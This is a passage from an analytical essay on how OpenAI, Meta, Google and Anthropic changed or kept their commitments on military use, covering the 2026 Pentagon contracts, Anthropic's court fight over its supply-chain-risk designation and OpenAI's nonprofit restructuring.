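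In December 2024 OpenAI formed a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and other weapons, to improve systems that detect and stop hostile drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive. In January 2024 Felix had said that the policy forbade any use of OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, "including by the military". The partnership breached that rule if a device for bringing down drones counts as a weapon. Most people would probably say it does, though someone who wrote the rule to prevent aggression might not.

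The Pentagon contracts of 2025 went further. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) uses documents the site obtained to show that OpenAI and the other three companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage", for purposes that included "warfighting". The contracts also described future work to refine the models for "autonomous systems".

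OpenAI's ban counts as "revised" if judged only by the January 2024 wording, because the company kept a narrower rule against weapons. By mid-2025, however, it was selling its products for purposes that readers of the original ban would have assumed were prohibited.

### Meta keeps the words and makes an exception

Meta kept its ban but exempted some users. Anyone who downloads a Llama model accepts a usage policy, and the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to US agencies working on defence and national security and to their contractors, which NDTV, carrying a Bloomberg report, described as an exception to the policy.

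The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. According to *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Scale AI's use is hard to describe as anything except warfare, whereas Oracle's is office work.

Meta allowed some military use of Llama without changing its written ban. The 2025 Llama 4 licence terms, as copied in the software licence archive ScanCode LicenseDB, repeat the ban, and the Llama 3 policy still contained it in August 2026. Someone who read only the policy would conclude that Lockheed Martin may not use Llama. Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, thought that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own rules. It was probably not a breach,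 because the policy contains promises that users make to Meta, and Meta can release a user from them. The ban is best classed as "revised", though Meta can be criticised for putting the revision in a blog post and leaving the rule itself unchanged.

The ban had been weak from the start, because Meta can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Days before Meta made the exception, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an older Llama for military use. Meta called this unauthorised but could do little else. A good argument for the exception is that a ban the American military obeys and the Chinese military ignores is worse for the United States than no ban.

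Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, expected the world to settle on some open model as a standard, whether or not the United States took part, and wanted that standard to be American. He said governments were responsible for using AI lawfully and ethically.

### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified systems, but Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use it for "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon looked for replacements. It already had OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models on unclassified systems, with their ordinary safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). One person told Axios that the "all lawful use" standard hardly mattered on those systems, because people mostly used them to make slides. The standard matters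 more on classified systems, where the military plans operations and develops weapons.

xAI accepted the standard first. Its deal became public on 23 February, and a source quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) said that OpenAI was still "not close" to one. OpenAI signed four days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

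The company's own account is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI set out three red lines and quoted part of the contract. The two don't match exactly:

| OpenAI's stated red line | What the published contract text rules out |
|---|---|
| No use to direct autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
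| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions for which the same authorities require a person's approval |

Outside those limits, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had protections besides the contract. It runs the models in the cloud under its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers that look for forbidden uses. It does not install them on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and OpenAI can end the contract if the government violates it.

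### Whether the limits go beyond existing law

The main objection to the agreement is that these clauses forbid only what the law or the Pentagon's own rules already forbid. Jeremy Lewin, a US official, came close to confirming this when he wrote that the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and xAI refer to "certain existing legal authorities" and add some agreed safety mechanisms (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*).

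For weapons, the objection is largely right. No US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Democratic senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to the defence secretary. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. If the policy permits a weapon to choose its own target, the contract clause doesn't forbid it, even though OpenAI's red line would.

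OpenAI had two answers. One was that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own directive. This adds real protection, because the Pentagon can change a directive without Congress. However, the published passage gives a date only for the directive, and holding the Pentagon to the current version of a permissive policy adds no new limits.

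OpenAI's other, technical answer was that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device itself, so a cloud-only contract excludes such weapons. This argument is strong for a drone that has to keep flying when its radio link fails, but weaker for a model in a data centre that picks targets for other machines to hit. Suchman had made much the same point about command systems two years earlier. OpenAI's classifiers might catch such a use, but the protection would then depend on software that OpenAI controls and the public can't examine.

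OpenAI improved the contract's surveillance terms after signing it. On 28 February it said it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. On 2 March it announced new language that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. US agencies buy such data legally, so this clause goes beyond a promise to obey the law. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

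The change counts in OpenAI's favour, but it is also evidence that critics had found a gap the company had said wasn't there. The new clause still leaves room for some surveillance of Americans, because it covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and agencies can collect a great deal about Americans while targeting someone else. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allow this.

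One senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, resigned over the agreement. She left on "principle" on 7 March, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She supported a role for AI in national security, but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (ARY News, *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*, 2026). OpenAI responded that she had handled hardware and operations within the robotics division and had not led it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Altman's own description of the deal as "definitely rushed" suggests that she was right about the lack of deliberation.

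### What the released contracts add

In September 2026 The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They confirm part of OpenAI's account, since the amendment of 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which might show whether OpenAI can see enough to enforce its red lines. The released Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

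Another document that caused a dispute describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down a request. OpenAI had said in February that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work, so the clause would be embarrassing if OpenAI had agreed to it.

OpenAI denies that it did. Its spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. The government's own account kept changing, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and after some days said that it was not the final version. The Pentagon then stated that the phrase is in none of its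 active contracts with OpenAI. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict that it disclosed.)

Agencies sometimes misfile drafts, and both parties to the contract now give the same account, so the denial is more likely true than not. It still establishes that the Pentagon asked for such a model. Neither side had released the final text when the article appeared.

### Google signs, with fewer controls than OpenAI

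Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026 to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web cautioned in *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* that the phrase came from one anonymous source. A Pentagon official then confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

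Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the two agreed the military shouldn't use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

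If those reports are accurate, OpenAI's agreement is stronger than Google's, because OpenAI can refuse a use by adjusting its filters, while Google has promised to adjust its filters on request. xAI has published no limits, so outsiders have only Lewin's remark about agreed safety mechanisms.

Google's remaining position is also far narrower than its old one. It ruled out weapons in 2018, but in 2026 a spokesperson supported a "consensus" against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which does not rule out any weapon that has a human operator.

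On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses could otherwise happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Eight years earlier, a petition with thousands of signatures, backed by resignations, had helped end Google's part in Maven. Google could leave Maven without giving up much else, but by 2026 its main rivals had already signed.

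After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February of that year from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported. Its 2018 list might well have ruled out the same project. Google has therefore still turned down military work since deleting the list, but it now decides case by case and in private. OpenAI entered the contest in a limited role, turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection. According to Axios, xAI was the only leading AI developer to bid for the drone software itself.

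On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), for "lawful operational use" on classified networks (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). In August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, where Gemini was already available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By 11 September the Pentagon was deploying versions of leading models tuned for military use and preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

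### Do democracies need these suppliers?

The companies' defenders make a serious argument that American soldiers and allies will be in more danger if China's army uses the best AI its country can build while the best American developers refuse on principle to work with the US military. Some uses of military AI also save lives. Axios gave the example of a weapon that destroys a swarm of attacking drones faster than any person could react, but has a small chance of firing on a civilian aircraft. A decent person might be willing to build that weapon.

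The Pentagon argues that the military, not software executives, should decide how AI is used in war, and that it can't run an operation while arguing with a supplier about each use. This argument has force whatever one thinks of the current Pentagon. Even Khlaaf, one of the sharpest critics of these deals, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies now make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

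Much of this reasoning supports supplying the military, which the companies had already found ways to do. Google's 2018 text allowed work on cybersecurity and logistics, and OpenAI could have made a named exception for DARPA's software project. An argument for deleting the weapons rules has to explain why the companies should work on weapons, and neither Hassabis and Manyika nor Felix explained that in public.

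Deferring to an elected government also means more when the legislature has set rules and voters can read the terms. At the end of April 2026, Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI. One proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give a human operator at least five seconds before an AI weapon fires, so that approval isn't automatic. In July, Warren was still asking the Pentagon for the full text of the eight agreements and whether OpenAI's terms matched those the company had announced in February.

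## Anthropic's two limits on Pentagon use

Of the four AI companies that won Pentagon awards in July 2025, only Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. It would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions and, by the end of September 2026, had won one case and lost the other.

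### What Anthropic allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The July 2025 award of up to $200 million was to run for two years. Until 2026 the Pentagon recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supplier.

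By January 2026, Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for Pentagon work. The policy had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic could enforce either limit only through the contract. It couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, so if an intelligence officer had used Claude to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports. Claude Gov had monitoring software that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything.

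The limits were also narrow. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. The weapons limit, on its ordinary meaning, lets the military use Claude to suggest targets as long as a person decides whether to strike. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were far less restrictive than Google's 2018 list, since deleted, which ruled out weapons in general. Anyone who thinks AI companies should stay out of war could fairly complain that Anthropic had conceded most of what mattered before the dispute started.

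### From the first demand to the removal order

The Pentagon first told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, when the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two limits. From 4 December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

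On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would then have contradicted department-wide policy. Both sides were also arguing in public by then. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February.

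Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military can't do without it.

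Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the technology could not safely and reliably support some uses, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

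Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." No deal followed. On 5 March (6 March in the appeals court's account) the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, or by early September. On 11 September, after that deadline, the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work off Claude.

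### What the designation does to contractors

The designation affects far more than Anthropic's own contracts with the Pentagon. Many companies build Claude into products they sell to the military, and the designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April. A company writing software for the Air Force has to use a different model in that software, but it can still use Claude for customers unconnected to the military.

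Hegseth's post of 27 February would have taken away that second freedom too. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. But until Lin blocked the order on 26 March, contractors had to take it seriously. Law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that they reconsider their ties to Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched from Claude to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

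### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
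|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | As the majority read it, "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, with or without a bad motive |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
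| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at a company openly insisting on contract terms. The government's rationale rested entirely on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government stopped defending Michael's original claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

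The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Before designating a company, the secretary must find that no milder measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none was available but didn't tell Congress which ones he had considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

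Lin's most serious finding was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that nobody who feared sabotage would have told Anthropic a deal was close a day after designating it, or discussed working with it on Claude Mythos a few weeks later. She overturned the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

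The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling did not affect the other case because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

The D.C. Circuit had favoured the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

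Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September decision, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old ones forever.

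The majority also thought Hegseth did not have to look for something milder than a full exclusion. He could reasonably make "a clean break" rather than investigate every way that every major contractor might use Claude. Anthropic had also complained that it got no chance to respond before the designation took effect. The majority found any error harmless because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, considered the company's reply, and decided on 3 June to keep the designation.

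Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read the word as meaning only deliberate subversion and deceit. She thought Congress had not intended the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

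Henderson's reading fits the surrounding words better. The majority is right that the supplier's motives don't matter to a soldier whose software fails. But its reading would let a defence secretary designate almost any AI developer after a disagreement over terms, because every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training and most have terms of use.

The different statutes explain only part of the split between the courts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the 2010 law. But the statutes don't explain the disagreement over free speech, because the same First Amendment governs both cases. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for advocating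 AI regulation.

Both findings are partly true. The Pentagon would very probably have stopped buying Claude even if Anthropic had rejected its terms quietly. It is much less clear that the Pentagon would also have called the company a national security risk. Hegseth's announcement complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", complaints he would have had little reason to make about a supplier that had kept quiet.

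On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive.
- The Pentagon skipped the advance notice that Congress required and justified this with one sentence about urgency.
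- Anthropic received less procedural protection than the court's earlier decisions give to alleged foreign terrorist organisations.
- The majority overlooked evidence of retaliation in the government's own words.

The full court had not ruled by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the one under the 2010 law does not.

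### Who should decide how the military uses Claude

The government's best argument is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that it can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because elected officials, unlike corporations, answer to the public for wars.

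Two episodes made this worry concrete for the Pentagon. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a commander it would sound like having to phone a supplier during a battle. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

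These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. Anthropic never disputed its right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military's work elsewhere. The designation needs a further justification, and the best one is that contractors might otherwise leave Claude in military products without the Pentagon's knowledge. The D.C. majority gave this weight. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memorandum. Some of the sharpest criticism of the designation came from the right. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called it "plain old bullying".

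Anthropic defended its weapons limit mainly on grounds of reliability. Language models make mistakes, and Anthropic did not think Claude was yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill the wrong people. In an email on 15 January, Amodei stressed that Anthropic based the proposal on its understanding of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise.

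The government's side lent this argument some support. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said the model "is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were explaining why the Pentagon might distrust Anthropic. But if Claude is that unpredictable, the military has an equally good reason not to let Claude or a competitor's model kill people without human approval.

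Anthropic's case for the surveillance limit relies less on technical expertise. It argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Agencies' purchases from data brokers show that the gap in the law is real. Still, an AI company has no special authority to decide how much surveillance Americans should live with, and a better answer would come from Congress. Until Congress provides one, Anthropic can reasonably decline to sell a tool for that purpose, and a government that wants one can look for another seller.

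The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little in its daily work, and the two sides were fighting mostly over who had the right to set them. That would also explain why neither could easily give way. If Anthropic dropped the limits because the Pentagon promised not to need them, it would have none left if the Pentagon changed its mind. The Pentagon could expect other suppliers to ask for their own limits once it accepted Anthropic's.

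### A limit kept, and what it cost

Anthropic's two limits count as "kept under test". The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove them by a deadline and threatened serious penalties, but Anthropic refused. Anthropic had written both limits into its terms long before the dispute, so its refusal is better evidence that it honours old promises than its restriction of Claude Mythos is.

The verdict covers only what Anthropic would agree to. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the military obeyed the limits while using Claude. The "very close" email also leaves some doubt about how firmly Anthropic would have held to its exact wording. The two sides were still trading drafts on 4 March, and a compromise might have softened the limits. Anthropic's other restrictions on military use did not hold in the same way. It had already relaxed some for national security customers and had offered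 to give up most of the rest.

The cost was large, but estimates of it come mostly from Anthropic, which had good reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses. It told the San Francisco court that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By September it said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because by then her injunction was protecting the company from the broadest measures.

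The losses that outsiders can identify are smaller. They include whatever remained of the agreement, which was worth up to $200 million, and the partner that switched models for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic has also lost its position as the only leading developer on classified networks, and with it the chance to sell the Pentagon later versions of Claude. Even by the lowest of these estimates, Anthropic gave up far more than Amazon did with its moratorium on police face recognition.

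Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon still got AI on the terms it wanted because OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted some form of "lawful use" language. Anthropic did force a public argument about the two uses. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

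The refusal is only limited evidence that Anthropic will keep its other promises. The Pentagon demanded a specific change by a specific hour while reporters watched, so Anthropic could not have given way unnoticed. Many of its safety promises depend on its own judgement of how dangerous a model is, and keeping them would mean slowing its research rather than turning away a customer. In the same week that it defied Hegseth, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind.

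## Nonprofit control of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it added a for-profit company in 2019, it promised that the nonprofit's board would control the company. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control, then dropped the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can block unsafe releases, but no longer manages the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so a public authority could hold OpenAI to this promise, unlike the promises about weapons and staged release.

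### The founding statement and the Charter

In its first announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), OpenAI described itself as a non-profit research company working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had raised only $137 million in cash, plus computing credits.

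The announcement stated OpenAI's purpose but did not name anything the organisation would refuse to do. Even so, few readers would have guessed that OpenAI would have shareholders within four years.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

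OpenAI's offer to stop competing with a rival is a red line with a stated trigger, and few companies make such an offer. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival was careful enough and how likely it was to succeed. It left the details to case-by-case agreements.

### How the profit cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing, far more than donors would give. It set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money, under the control of the nonprofit's board. According to *OpenAI LP* (2019), investors and employees had to agree in writing that the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

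OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of someone who put in $10 million:

- If the stake returns $400 million, the investor keeps all of it.
- If it returns $1 billion, the investor still keeps everything, but has now reached the cap.
- If it returns $5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $4 billion.

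A hundredfold cap on investors' returns would have no effect at most start-ups. But OpenAI was planning for the case where AGI made it one of the most valuable companies in history, and the nonprofit would then have received most of the money.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, notes that Altman put the figure in "single digits" in 2021. With a cap of five times the investment, the same $10 million could earn at most $50 million. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of five would rise to about 31 after ten years, so the limit would have loosened substantially even if OpenAI had kept it.

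OpenAI treated both promises as safety measures. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it described the Charter clause as an alternative to racing, and the cap as a way to keep profit from tempting it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

### The board dismisses Altman

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote in the decision. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. In May 2025, Fast Company's *OpenAI transitions to a public benefit company* (2025) described the board as full of people closer to Altman's goals.

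The board had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court reversed its decision. But it couldn't make the staff stay, and OpenAI would have been worth very little to anyone without them. The outcome may have had less to do with nonprofit control in general than with this particular dismissal, which the directors barely explained. A board that had published strong evidence of a safety problem might have kept more of the employees on its side. Still, any later director who considers overruling the chief executive will know that this attempt failed.

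### The plan of December 2024 and the retreat of May 2025

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. This company would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

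In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024), the company argued that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. The claim about what investors wanted is believable. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission, a restriction it had presented in 2019 as the main attraction of the design.

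Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, saw "red flags" and feared that a rich but sidelined nonprofit would leave the company free to become a normal business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, former OpenAI staff and others, asked the two attorneys general to step in. In *An Open Letter*, the campaign pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the governance safeguards were important to the mission, and asked why they had become obstacles a year later.

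Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan leaked. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so she represents its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating, because the nonprofit holds its assets there.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025) credited the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general. Jennings later described her part as "engagement and prompting" in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI may also have been motivated by a takeover bid from Musk, since the Financial Times had reported in February that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit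 as a defence against one.

Altman wrote in a letter to employees that the nonprofit oversaw and controlled the business, and that "will not change." He also announced the end of the profit cap, writing that it had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI but no longer did in a world with many strong competitors.

This argument has some merit, since competition should stop any one company from capturing unlimited profits. But if no investor was going to reach the cap, investors gained little from removing it except simpler paperwork, so the cap was worth fighting over only if somebody thought enormous returns were still possible.

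### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This table is based on the comparison of the three structures in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

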